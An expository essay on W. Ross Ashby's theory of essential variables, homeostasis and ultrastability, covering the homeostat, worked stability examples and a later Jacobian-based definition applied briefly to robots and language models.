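# Ashby's Essential Variables: Regulation for Survival in Organisms and Artificial Agents

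## The question Ashby set out to answer

William Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wanted to explain how a brain that obeys the ordinary laws of physics and chemistry can produce behaviour that serves the animal's needs. His explanation rests on what he called essential variables, which are the quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within certain limits for an animal to live. Ashby (1952) set out the theory in his book *Design for a Brain*. In *The Ratio Club*, Husbands and Holland (2008) note a recent revival of his ideas in artificial life and AI.

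Ashby took a degree in zoology at Cambridge and then trained as a doctor at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. In May 1928, while still at medical school, he began a private journal about the nervous system, which he kept for the rest of his life. According to ashby.info's *Biography*, which his daughter Jill wrote partly from his own notes, the journal had nothing to do with his paid work in mental hospitals. From 1947 to 1959 he was at Barnwood House, a private hospital in Gloucester, where he directed research and studied the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy. While there, he built the homeostat, a machine that demonstrated his theory, and finished the book in December 1950. In June 1959 he wrote in the journal that he had solved the problem he had set himself 31 years earlier.

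In September 1949 Ashby went to the first meeting of the Ratio Club, a London dining club which Alan Turing later joined. Its founder, the neurologist John Bates, wanted members who had reached the ideas of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, before Wiener's 1948 book appeared. Ashby easily met this requirement. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists his paper "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium" from 1940.

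### Why behaviour changes for the better

Physiologists had shown in many ways how closely the brain resembles a machine, for instance in its dependence on chemical reactions and on intact anatomical paths. Psychologists had shown that living things behave in ways that deserve the words "purposeful" or "adaptive", however hard those words are to define. Some scientists had declared the two findings incompatible. Ashby accepted both and asked what kind of machine would fit them.

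Ashby set reflexes aside because inheritance explains them. An animal inherits a good mechanism for coughing because animals that could not clear their windpipes tended to die. Learned behaviour cannot be explained this way. A trainer can teach a dog to salivate at the sound of a bell and later teach the same dog not to, so the dog's genes cannot have fixed the response. There are also too few genes to specify the brain's wiring in detail. Ashby put the human total at about 50,000 genes and 10 billion neurons, and later counts found fewer genes and more neurons.

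Learning usually improves behaviour as well as changing it. Ashby's main example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer as the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal. Ashby asked what changes in the brain during learning, and "why does the behaviour usually change for the better?" A plentiful supply of energy does not explain the improvement, because activity without co-ordination tends to destroy the system that produces it. A car with a full tank and no driver, for example, will wreck itself sooner with its engine running.

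The difficulty is greatest at the level of individual neurons. Suppose an engine-driver with his hand on the throttle sees a signal. Excitation from his retina has to pass through the nervous system to the muscles that close the throttle if the light is red, or to those that open it if the light is green. The neurons have no conception of "red", "green", "train" or "accident", yet the train runs safely.

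Whether a neuron's activity is correct depends on what is happening elsewhere. Ashby allowed that some simple reactions may work through separate chains of nerve cells, as if the driver had one leading from red to "close" and another from green to "open". But if the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, bending the elbow opens the throttle instead of closing it, so the same activity in the same neurons is now wrong. Similarly, a movement of the tongue during chewing is harmless while the teeth are parting but a mistake when they are about to meet. Nobody could therefore build an artificial brain by giving each part the "correct" properties one at a time, and the parts would have to co-ordinate themselves.

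Ashby refused to explain any action by the benefit it would bring, because the appearance of purpose was what he had to explain. He assumed that the nervous system and its surroundings are determinate, meaning that the same state always leads to the same behaviour. He also left out consciousness. He thought the fact of one's own awareness was more certain than any other, but he held that science can deal only with what one person can demonstrate to another. Learning also does not seem to need awareness. Many cyclists, for example, have turned left hundreds of times without noticing that they first steer slightly to the right. His theory therefore covers how an animal or machine behaves, but not whether it feels anything.

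### States, paths and parameters

Ashby wanted definitions that would apply equally to a cat and a clock. He defined a variable as any measurable quantity that has a definite value at each instant, and his test was whether a pointer on a dial could show it. A system is a list of variables that an experimenter chooses to watch, and its state is the set of values those variables have at one instant. Two variables are enough to describe a swinging pendulum, the angle of the string and the speed at which that angle changes. As the pendulum swings, its state traces a path, which Ashby called a "line of behaviour". He called the complete pattern of paths, from every possible starting state, the system's field.

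The list of variables has to be long enough to predict what the system will do next. Someone who has just drunk a glucose solution may have 120 milligrams of glucose in every 100 millilitres of blood, but that figure alone is not enough to predict the next one, because the level could be rising or falling. If the experimenter adds the rate of change as a second variable, the level becomes roughly predictable. A system is "absolute", or state-determined, when each state leads to only one path, however the system reached that state.

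A parameter is a quantity outside the list that still affects what the listed variables do. The length of the pendulum's string is one. In modern notation, with θ for the angle, ω for its rate of change, g for the acceleration due to gravity and L for the length of the string, the pendulum obeys

dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ.

The string's length, L, stays constant throughout a swing but affects every path. In Ashby's example, a pendulum with a 40-centimetre string that leaves the vertical at 147 degrees per second passes through 14 degrees at 129 degrees per second. With a 60-centimetre string, it reaches 21 degrees at 121 degrees per second. The two swings start from the same state but follow different paths because changing a parameter changes the field.

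As long as every parameter stays fixed, a state-determined system can only follow the paths of its one field. A kitten that acquires a new way of behaving towards fires has acquired a new field, so some parameter must have changed. No one adjusted that parameter from outside, so it must lie within the system. Ashby could now ask more exactly what makes such internal parameters change in the right direction.

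### Feedback and stability

A system has feedback when its parts affect one another in a loop. James Watt's governor for the steam engine is the classic case. The engine spins a pair of weights, which swing outwards as it speeds up. Their movement narrows the steam valve, and the engine slows. If the engine runs too slowly, the weights drop and the valve opens.

A thermostat shows what Ashby meant by stability. Suppose it controls a water bath at 37 °C and somebody warms the bath to 40 °C. The temperature will fall back, perhaps dropping to 36 °C on the way, but will predictably stay between 36 and 40. If the maker had fitted one component backwards, warm water would bring on more heating, and we could predict no upper limit below the melting point of the solder. Ashby called a path that starts in a given region of states stable if it never leaves that region, and a system stable in the region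 if all its paths there are stable. This definition allows the variables to change. A good thermostat keeps the temperature steady by reacting vigorously to small changes.

Stability is a property of the whole system. In a gas thermostat, heat swells a capsule, which moves a lever, which turns a tap. The tap controls the flow of gas, and so the size of the flame and the temperature of the capsule. A designer can fix the direction of every link but one and still not know whether the device will work. Two stable systems can form an unstable one when joined, and two unstable systems can form a stable one. Stability therefore cannot be found by inspecting a part, and neither can correctness, as in the engine-driver's puzzle. Ashby built his theory on this match between a mechanical property and a psychological one.

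Others had already connected feedback with purpose. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace feedback engineering back to a water clock of the second century BCE and describe how Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, the kind that opposes a deviation from a target. Ashby agreed that feedback refutes the old saying that machines act blindly, since an automatic anti-aircraft gun can use radar echoes from its own shell-bursts to correct its next shot. But an engineer connected the gun, the governor and the thermostat the right way round, and nobody does that for the kitten. Ashby therefore asked what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held its temperature steady.

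Ashby sometimes claimed too much for stability. In the book's second edition (1960), he wrote that all isolated state-determined systems move towards equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander over nearly all the states open to them and never settle. The problem of the kitten does not depend on this general claim, because it requires only a system that keeps changing its settings while it is unstable.

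### Homeostasis

The body has many mechanisms that keep its internal conditions steady, and the American physiologist Walter Cannon had named this steadiness homeostasis. In *The Wisdom of the Body*, Cannon (1932) explained that the word "equilibrium" suited simple closed systems in which known forces balance, whereas in a living body the heart, lungs, kidneys and nerves may all have to work together to hold one quantity steady. He described homeostasis as a condition "which may vary, but which is relatively constant." To regulate body temperature, for example, the skin flushes and sweats to lose heat when the body overheats, and the muscles shiver to produce heat when it cools. Ashby generalised from many such cases that when a disturbance starts to push a variable out of its normal range, the beginning of that change triggers a mechanism that opposes it.

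Bechtel and Bich argue that, under the influence of cybernetics, physiology narrowed Cannon's idea of homeostasis to negative feedback towards a fixed set point, or preferred value. Critics then pointed to many cases that this version misses. In a fever the body maintains a higher temperature than usual, a hibernating mammal maintains a lower one, and daily rhythms prepare the body for changes that have not yet happened. The criticism only partly applies to Ashby. He required variables to stay within limits, which allows the preferred value to move between them. But nearly all his examples are of mechanisms that react after a disturbance has begun.

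Ashby also extended Cannon's idea from the body to behaviour. Sweating cools an animal only if the surrounding air can take up more moisture, so even this inborn mechanism works partly through the environment. A thirsty fish need only swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a safe way down to the river. Ashby saw such cases as a continuous series in which the same principle applies throughout. The cat that shifts its place by the fire belongs in this series too, because its movements keep its skin temperature within limits, as sweating and shivering do for its internal temperature.

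### Organism and environment as one system

If regulation works through an organism's surroundings, the analysis has to include them. Ashby defined an organism's environment as the variables that affect the organism and those that its behaviour affects. He then treated organism and environment as a single state-determined system.

A bicycle and its rider show why. If the rider pulls back the right handlebar, the front wheel turns and the points where the tyres touch the road move to the right. His weight is now too far to the left, so he begins to fall that way. The fall stimulates the balance organs in his ears and, if he is a practised cyclist, the resulting nerve impulses make his right hand push forward again. This loop runs through the handlebar, road, ear and muscle. Someone who studied only the rider's nerves could not explain how he stays upright, because that depends on the bicycle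 too.

Laboratory work had tended to hide such loops. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments on conditioned reflexes, the bell makes the dog salivate, but the saliva has no effect on the bell. Experimenters cut the loop because a one-way chain is easier to analyse. An animal living freely always affects its environment and is affected by it in turn. Even walking on a smooth pavement depends on feedback from the legs. The disease tabes dorsalis blocks sensory signals on their way to the brain and severely disrupts the patient's walk, even though it leaves the outgoing commands intact.

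The line between organism and environment is partly a choice. A sculptor's chisel can count as part of the agent that shapes the marble or as part of the material that the sculptor's nervous system has to control. A child must learn to chew bread without biting its tongue, and for the child's brain both bread and tongue are environment. Ashby warned that the properties he ascribed to "the system" belonged to the whole, and that finding what each part contributed would take further work. Adaptation is therefore always to particular surroundings, and a brain that keeps an animal alive in one place may not do so in another.

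### Ashby's answer in outline

Ashby calls behaviour adaptive when it keeps the essential variables within their limits. When behaviour pushes one of them too far, this causes some internal setting to jump to a new value, without any prediction of whether that value will be better. The jumps stop only when the organism reaches a setting that keeps the variables within limits in its present surroundings. The behaviour that lasts therefore favours survival, even though no part of the brain represents what "better" means.

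The process does not depend on living tissue, and Ashby believed that by the same principle "a machine's behaviour may be made as adaptive as we please". An engineer could give an artificial agent variables that it must keep within limits and let it find out how. There are separate questions about whether the agent would then have its own goals or only its maker's goals in another form, and whether people could safely live alongside it.

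## What makes a variable essential

Ashby's theory requires a way to tell which of an animal's many variables keep it alive. He wanted to use only measurements, and death is hard to define by measurement. Matter and energy are indestructible, so a body can go through very large physical and chemical changes without any of them plainly amounting to death. But a live horse and a dead one sell for different prices, and Ashby concluded that there must be an objective difference between them.

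Ashby's essential variables and their limits both depend on the species. A man can cut his hair from 4 inches to 1 without harm, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30.

Ashby called variables essential if they are closely related to survival and so closely linked that a marked change in one leads sooner or later to marked changes in the others. For example, when a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its body cools to room temperature, and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

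An experimenter can look for essential variables without knowing any physiology, by starting animals of one species from many different states and watching what follows. The animal recovers from a large change in some variables, but after a large change in the essential ones, its deviations grow until it has become something very different. Ashby conceded that the test would not sharply separate essential variables from inessential ones. He needed only a rough order of importance, and none of his arguments relied on a particular order.

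The test leaves some cases open. A rat that loses a toe neither regrows it nor gets steadily worse, which matches neither of Ashby's patterns. The size of the change also matters, since blood pressure soon recovers from a drop of 5 millimetres of mercury. A careful experimenter would therefore also look for each variable's limits by finding the largest change from which the animal recovers.

### From survival to stability

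Ashby said that an animal survives when its path takes no essential variable outside given limits. In modern notation, if the essential variables are x₁ to xₙ, and each xᵢ has a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ, the viability region is

V = {x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i},

and the animal survives for as long as its state x stays in V. It dies if even one variable leaves its range, however healthy the others are.

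Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. He rejected another definition, that an animal behaves adaptively when it responds correctly to a stimulus. That definition assumes an experimenter who supplies the stimulus, whereas a free animal and its surroundings constantly affect each other. "Correctly" could also only mean whatever the experimenter thought the animal ought to do. Ashby's criterion avoids both problems.

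These definitions alone make adaptation a kind of stability. Adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a system that is stable in the viability region. Whether the definitions capture what biologists mean by adaptation is a question of fact, and Ashby admitted that a full answer would require comparing them with everything known about behaviour.

Ashby drew some support from the psychologist William McDougall, who never used the concept explicitly. McDougall had contrasted a billiard ball, which stays wherever it comes to rest, with a guinea pig, which runs back to its hole each time someone pushes it away. He thought this kind of persistence was characteristic of living things. Ashby considered the guinea pig's behavior about as clear an example of stability as anyone could choose.

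He also argued that survival requires stability unless the environment is completely inactive, because outside forces and the passage of time can push the essential variables any distance. An animal that always kept these variables within their limits could die only of old age. Real animals meet infections, famines and enemies that they cannot withstand, so a stabilising mechanism improves their chances without guaranteeing survival.

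Some critics doubt that stability is the right idea for living things. Stefano Franchi argued that Ashby's work leads to a view of organisms as passive, "sleeping" machines. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013) replies that living systems must be active to stay within their limits. Ashby had said much the same, though he valued the activity only as a means to constancy.

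Kathryn Nave's criticism is harder to answer. According to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (2025), she argues that organisms are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism. She is criticising a later theory, the free energy principle, which explains behaviour as an effort to avoid unexpected inputs, but her argument is also relevant to Ashby. His definition allows a body to replace all its material while its temperature holds steady, but does not explain how a body with a temperature to regulate comes to exist.

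### Blood glucose and the kitten

Blood glucose illustrates the definition. According to Ashby, the level should not fall below about 60 milligrams per 100 millilitres, or the tissues will lack their main source of energy. It should not rise above about 180, or there will be "other undesirable effects". If it drops below about 70, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose. The falling level also stimulates appetite, and the animal eats. If the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, which makes the liver take glucose out of the blood. The muscles and skin also remove some, and above 180 the kidneys excrete it into the urine.

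These five activities all reduce the swings in blood glucose. Ashby regarded this reduction as the objective form of adaptation. An experimenter could in principle measure it by comparing a variable's range when the mechanism is working with its range when nothing opposes the disturbance.

The figures are also relevant to a puzzle about the definition. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the organism, and in what sense the variable is essential if the organism survives. The question matters because, in Ashby's theory, an animal changes its way of behaving only after an essential variable has gone out of bounds. If that meant death, no animal could learn this way.

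The lower end of the glucose example suggests a solution. The body starts to respond when the level falls to 70, before it reaches the limit of 60, so the value that triggers a response can lie inside the limits. At the upper end, however, the kidneys begin to act at 180, which is also the limit, and the effects beyond it are "undesirable" but not necessarily fatal. Ashby therefore used "limits" in his own example for both the edge of survival and the edge of normal function.

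Ashby seems to have noticed the problem. ashby.info's *Essential variables*, an index to his journal, lists a 1950 design for a machine whose essential variables and internal settings have separate limits. In 1957 he wrote that "essential" and "vital" variables should be distinguished. Di Paolo traces the problem to Ashby's equating adaptation with viability. Separate limits remove the contradiction, but they don't explain how an organism's warning level comes to be set at a useful value. Natural selection can explain this for glucose, but not for a danger the species has never met.

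The example of the kitten and the fire applies the same criterion to learned behaviour, with skin temperature as the variable. A kitten fails the criterion if it burns itself or sits too far from the fire on a cold day, while an experienced cat meets it. An observer can check this with a thermometer, without knowing what has changed in the cat's brain.

Skin temperature is a less clear case of an essential variable than blood pressure, since a kitten usually recovers from a singed paw. It would rank lower in Ashby's rough order of importance, and it matters partly as a warning of worse injury.

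Ashby also pointed out that "adaptation" has two meanings. It can refer to a species that did not shiver evolving into one that did, or to an animal that has inherited the mechanism starting to shiver when it gets cold. Learning has the same two stages. The kitten first has to learn how to deal with fires, by a process that the definition doesn't explain, and the cat then uses what it learned whenever a coal falls.

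### Disturbances, regulators and survival

In 1956 Ashby restated the definition in a form that does not depend on physiology. He imagined a cat attacking a mouse that can be in any of the states M₁ to Mₙ. The first k states count as "living mouse". They include many postures and temperatures, and the mouse may have two ears or one. The remaining states include a mouse in four pieces and a solution of amino acids in the cat's blood. The attack C changes the mouse from state Mᵢ to C(Mᵢ), and the mouse survives if C(Mᵢ) is among the first k states.

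Suppose a mouse has ten possible states, M₁ to M₁₀, and is alive in the first five. An attack that takes it from M₂ to M₄ leaves it alive, and one that takes it from M₂ to M₉ kills it. The mouse always survives if the attack, C, takes each of M₁ to M₅ to a state that is also among M₁ to M₅. The set of living states is then stable under the attack, so the link between survival and stability holds even without numerical variables.

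Ashby then separated the thing that protects an animal from the thing it protects:

D → F → E

D is the source of disturbances, E is the set of essential variables and F is the regulator, which stands between them and reduces the effect of D on E. A tortoise's shell is a regulator, and so is a human brain. F can also include parts of the environment, such as a rabbit's burrow or a swordsman's sword. Ashby used the Greek letter η for the states of E that count as "living" or "good". The same diagram covers machines:

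| System | Disturbances (D) | Regulator (F) | Essential variables (E) | Good states (η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bath | Cold water, draughts, cold objects | The thermostat and heater | Temperature | About 36–37 °C |
| Aircraft on automatic pilot | Gusts, moving passengers, uneven thrust | Pilot mechanism, ailerons, rudder | Yaw, pitch and roll | All three within certain limits |
| Bicycle and rider | Anything that threatens to tip the bicycle | The rider's nerves and muscles, and the steering | Angle from the vertical | Small deviations |

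The diagram widened the meaning of "essential" beyond survival. A water bath at 30 °C has stopped doing what its owner wants, but it has not died, so Ashby described its good states as the ones somebody desires.

### Archimedes, salmon and civilised life

Ashby thought that much adult human behaviour, perhaps all of it, fits the definition. A house keeps the air at a steadier temperature and the skin dry, and its chimneys keep indoor smoke near zero, the best level. Travelling by car protects the feet and conserves the body's food reserves, while the car's springs soften jolts and its brakes prevent violent collisions. In an aphorism published by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby pities Molière's M. Jourdain, who discovers that he has been speaking prose all his life and must now accept that he has been behaving homeostatically as well.

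The car is a weaker example than the house. For fatigue, Ashby compared driving with walking, but for brakes and headlights, he compared a car that has them with one that does not. Walkers do not collide with things at 50 miles an hour, so the brakes partly restore a safety that the car took away. Some human conduct, such as a hunger strike, does not fit Ashby's account at all, because the striker deliberately pushes essential variables towards their limits.

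Ashby found a way to count profits as an essential variable, even though nobody tries to keep them within a range. According to ashby.info, in 1953 he considered a variable with a lower limit of zero and no upper limit. If random disturbances are likely, the best strategy is to make the variable as large as possible, as firms do with profits. A system that only needs to stay above a lower limit may therefore behave just like one whose goal is to maximize the variable.

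Ashby himself raised the most awkward case when he asked whether the behaviour of the Roman soldier who killed the mathematician Archimedes at the fall of Syracuse was better adapted than Archimedes's. He said the question was not easy to answer, and that his theory was mainly about simpler creatures, though it did apply to some human activities. This retreats considerably from his claim, a few pages earlier, that civilised life is no exception.

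A better reply could start from Ashby's own measure of adaptiveness, which was the tendency of behaviour to promote survival. Behaviour with a strong tendency to do so can still fail against a severe disturbance, so one death does not prove that Archimedes had the less adaptive habits. But a life devoted to geometry might be more dangerous than a life devoted to staying safe, and the definition would then count the cautious life as better adapted. That is acceptable if "adapted" means only "likely to stay alive", and Ashby gave no reason to think that it also means living well.

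Reproduction is a problem for Ashby's definition even in simple animals. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, which takes its essential variables far outside their limits. Ashby compared his definition with the biologist Holmes's classification, which divided adaptive behaviour into the kinds that maintain the individual and the kinds that maintain the race. Ashby claimed only that survival was the right measure for the first group.

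Ashby's later writing extended the theory to the survival of genes. In 1956 he argued that patterns of genes are what survive over the ages, and that bodies and brains exist because they protect the genes that build them. On this view, a salmon that dies after spawning has done its job. In the summary of the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, which Cosma Shalizi quotes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby describes self-reproducing forms as "specially resistant" to disturbance. In an aphorism quoted by the Cybernetics Society, he called mutual help "the selfishness of the species".

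These answers disagree about whose survival counts. A parent who goes hungry to feed a child helps both the parent's genes and the species. A swimmer who drowns while saving an unrelated stranger may do nothing for the swimmer's own genes. According to ashby.info, Ashby wrote in his journal in 1952 that competing essential variables create the same problem whether they belong to one person or to many, because the people in a society are as closely joined as the parts of a person. On this view, parent and child would form one system in which one member's hunger competes with the other's, though someone still has to decide how far the system extends.

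### Who chooses the variables

Ashby acknowledged the observer's part in these decisions, writing in 1956 that "we" restrict the words "living mouse" to certain states for reasons of practicality and convenience. The observer has little choice with an animal, because its essential variables are so closely linked that they tend to fail together. An observer who moved the boundary slightly would still classify nearly every mouse the same way.

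The observer has more freedom to choose the essential variables when death is not at stake. Ashby proposed to measure motor co-ordination by how far a movement strays from a standard line, such as the path of an expert fencer's foil. He said that the line is "given arbitrarily", usually from knowledge of how a normal limb moves. Robot designers have similar freedom. Di Paolo describes an experiment in which the essential variables of a light-seeking robot were the activity levels of its artificial neurons, although a neuron that became too active would not have destroyed the robot.

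In 1957 Ashby tried to define essential variables for machines without mentioning anyone's wishes. According to ashby.info's summary, they are the parameters whose change would alter the machine's "canonical representation", the equations that describe its behaviour. On this account, a variable is essential if changing it turns the machine into a different machine. The following year he added that a variable can be essential to an organism yet lie outside it. The oxygen in a submarine would be an example. Neither idea explains why a machine should be better off for remaining the same machine. Philosophers also still dispute whether limits that a designer imposes can ever be a system's own.

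### Deriving the variables from a system's dynamics

In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, Balduzzi (2026) seeks a standard of better and worse that does not depend on an observer's choice. Balduzzi needs this standard to explain valence, the goodness or badness of an experience, and proposes using how responsive the system is.

The Jacobian matrix measures how strongly a system's internal parameters affect its actions. It has a row for each action and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that action changes as the parameter changes. The size of the matrix, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If ‖J‖ is zero, nothing inside the system affects what it does. Balduzzi calls the set of such states the terminal set, which corresponds roughly to death. As the system approaches this set, the logarithm of the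 size, λ = log ‖J‖, falls towards minus infinity.

A variable e that the system carries within it is essential if it meets three conditions, where y stands for the system's actions and ė for the rate at which e changes:

- The system's actions affect it: ∂e/∂y ≠ 0.
- It affects how responsive the system is: dλ/de ≠ 0.
- It is precarious, which means that under some available action it would carry the system towards the terminal set: min over y of ⟨dλ/de, ė(y)⟩ < 0.

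Balduzzi illustrates this with a simulated body that has an energy reserve E. The reserve multiplies all the body's activity by m = E/(E + E₀), where E₀ is a constant. The body's actions refill the reserve, so it meets the first condition. Differentiating log m gives

dλ/dE = E₀ / (E(E + E₀)),

which is positive, so it meets the second. Without refilling, the reserve leaks away at a rate κE, where κ is a constant, and λ falls at the rate κE₀/(E + E₀). The reserve is therefore precarious as well. When E is nine times E₀, this rate is one tenth of κ. When E is one ninth of E₀, it is nine tenths of κ, so the same proportional leak carries a nearly empty body towards the terminal set nine times as fast.

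Balduzzi says the definition allows essential variables to be identified from a system's dynamics "rather than stipulated". Ashby's displacement test also relied on dynamics, so the two approaches differ less than this suggests. But the new definition replaces Ashby's vague endpoint, a machine that has become "something very different", with an exact one. It also requires the system to be able to affect the variable, which Ashby did not. It considers only quantities within the system, so it excludes the submarine's oxygen. The observer still has to decide where the system ends, which of its outputs count as actions and how long to watch it.

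The definition excludes a language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what text it produces. Damage to the weights can ruin the model, but Balduzzi argues that this vulnerability isn't enough to make them essential, because the model does nothing to avoid or repair the damage. Cutting the power would also move the model towards its terminal set, but nothing the model does affects the power supply. Ashby's test doesn't clearly settle whether the weights are essential. They stay constant in ordinary use, and damage to them gets neither better nor worse, much like the rat's missing toe.

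The two approaches disagree about a robot that recharges its own battery. In Ashby's terms, the charge is a good candidate for an essential variable, because the robot stops if it runs out and the robot's behaviour keeps it from running out. Balduzzi says such a robot does not sustain itself, because it stays fully responsive until the battery cuts out, so a falling charge does not bring it gradually closer to the terminal set. A robot that became less responsive as its charge fell, and that had learned to recharge, would count as sustaining itself. This seems a fine distinction to rest so much on. In Balduzzi's own simulated body, a nearly full reserve has very little effect on responsiveness, and the difference between very little and none decides whether a variable is essential.

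## How a system finds behaviour that keeps it alive

Ultrastability is Ashby's name for the blind search by which the kitten learns to behave safely near a fire. An ultrastable system changes its own settings until it is stable.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. The fast one runs between the organism and its environment. The kitten's movement changes how much heat reaches its skin, and the heat affects what it does next. While the settings in its brain stay fixed, this loop has a single field, and a kitten whose field leads into the fire will keep going there. The slow loop runs from the essential variables to the settings. If the kitten's skin gets too hot, a setting jumps to a new value, which gives the fast loop a new field. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes the slow loop as second-order feedback, because it acts on the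 mechanisms that do the regulating.

According to Di Paolo, Ashby thought that many organisms face frequent small disturbances to their variables and occasional sudden changes in their parameters. The fast loop deals with the small disturbances, such as a coal falling from the grate. The slow loop deals with the parameter changes, such as a move to a house with a different kind of fire, where the old settings may no longer work.

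Ashby called a setting of this kind a step-function in 1952 and later a step-mechanism. It stays constant for a time and then jumps, and a state that makes it jump is called a critical state. For example, a fuse's resistance stays low until the current reaches a certain strength, and then becomes very high. A strand of elastic pulls in proportion to its length until it snaps. Ashby pointed out that almost any machine breaks in some way if its variables go far enough from their usual values, so parts that jump in response to extremes are common.

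The two loops together produce the following process:

1. The system follows the field that its present settings produce.
2. If its path never meets a critical state, no setting jumps and the field lasts.
3. If its path does meet one, a step-mechanism jumps and the field changes.
4. The system carries on under the new field from wherever it has got to, and either keeps that field or loses it in the same way.

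Ashby called a field terminal if it leads to no further jumps. If the critical states surround a region, terminal fields will nearly always keep the system inside it. An observer would see the system reject one field after another and then keep one, although no part of the system compares them.

The starting point affects which fields survive. In Ashby's illustration, a system with two variables goes through four fields. The third contains a stable resting state, but the path from the system's current point leads further out, so the system loses a field that would have brought it to rest from a different point.

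Ashby thought this also settled an old dispute about whether a machine can be both determinate and capable of spontaneous change. Someone who watches only the kitten's movements sees it switch from one way of behaving to another for no visible reason. If they could also watch the step-mechanisms, they would see a larger system with only one field, in which every jump follows from the state before it.

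### Why the settings must change before the limits

The critical states have to lie inside the limits so that the animal can try something new before it dies, just as the body starts to respond to a change in glucose before the level reaches a limit.

A small example shows how much depends on this gap. Suppose a system has one essential variable, x, and one setting, k, and each step multiplies x by k. The system draws a new k at random whenever x is beyond 10 in either direction, and it dies if x reaches 20 in either direction. From x = 4 with k = 2, x goes to 8 and then to 16, so the system draws again. What happens next depends on the draw:

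| New k | Next values of x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | It survives and keeps this setting |
| −0.5 | −8, 4, −2 | It survives and keeps this setting |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | It is alive but still beyond 10, so it draws again |
| −1.5 | −24 | It dies |

The setting of 0.9 would have brought x back towards zero, but too slowly to escape another draw.

If every k between −2 and 2 is equally likely, the system has a 62.5 per cent chance of surviving the step after x = 16, because it needs a k between −1.25 and 1.25. With a critical state at 5 instead of 10, it would have drawn a new k at x = 8 and survived the next step whatever k it drew. With a critical state at 20, the same as the limit, x would have gone from 16 to 32 and the system would have died before trying a new k. A lower critical state allows more trials, but it also makes the system discard more settings that were about to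 work.

A setting can also last without being any good. If x is exactly 0, it stays there even when k = 2, although a push to 0.1 would send it past 10 in seven steps. Ashby admitted that, because of such cases, his principle was not strictly true. He showed that small random disturbances tend to correct the problem, because they remove fragile fields and leave robust ones in place. Let s be the chance that a field survives one such disturbance without a further jump, and let φ(s) describe how often the search turns up terminal fields with each value of s. After many disturbances, the distribution of fields becomes

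λ(s) = A φ(s) / (1 − s),

where A is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the search turns up fields with s = 0.9 and s = 0.5 equally often, the system will end up with the first kind five times as often as the second. This assumes that the system survives each new search.

### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test this reasoning. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, traces it to a journal entry of 19 November 1946 and describes it as a bulky device made from military surplus parts. Ashby had built and tested it by 16 March 1948, with help from his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister (British Library, 2016). Turing had suggested that Ashby simulate it on the ACE, a computer Turing was designing, instead of building it. Ashby told Turing in a letter that the homeostat now existed and that he thought the ACE could imitate it (Archives Hub catalogue).

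The homeostat has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet turns, the wire picks up a different voltage, and the unit sends out a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. This current passes through coils in the other three units, which push on their magnets. Each unit also feeds its output back to itself. When one magnet moves, it therefore moves all the others, and their movements affect the first.

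Each of these 16 connections has two controls. One sets the direction of the push and the other sets its strength. With x₁ to x₄ for the positions of the magnets, the machine approximately follows the equations

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4,

where each a is the direction and strength of one connection, between −1 and 1. Some sets of values bring the magnets back to the centre after any small push. Others produce a runaway, in which the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

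An operator can set the connections by hand or leave them to the step-mechanisms, which are four stepping switches, one in each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, so together they have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers so that he could not build in a solution by accident. When a magnet swings to about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes, and the switch moves from one position to the next until the magnet comes back.

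Ashby describes a threshold below which the machine's electrical output leaves the switches alone, so the fast loop can correct a small push without losing a good setting. Haug, however, writes that the machine kept cycling through its random values as long as its output was not zero.

The machine is simpler than an animal in that the positions of its magnets are both its behaviour and its essential variables. A cat's movements are separate from its skin temperature and affect it only through the cat's surroundings.

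### What the homeostat did

Ashby began with a single unit connected to itself. When he pushed the magnet aside, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the polarity of the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet moved away from the centre until it passed the critical state, and the switch moved once, to a value that happened to be stable. When he reversed the polarity again, the switch moved through three values that failed to stabilise the magnet and stopped at a fourth that did.

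Ashby connected two units in a loop, setting the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and leaving the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to a switch. Such a loop can oppose a movement only if one connection reverses the movement and the other does not. When Ashby reversed the connection he controlled, the pair became unstable, and the switch moved to a value that reversed the other connection. An upward movement of magnet 2 now moved magnet 1 down instead of up. When he repeated the test, the switch needed three moves to restore stability.

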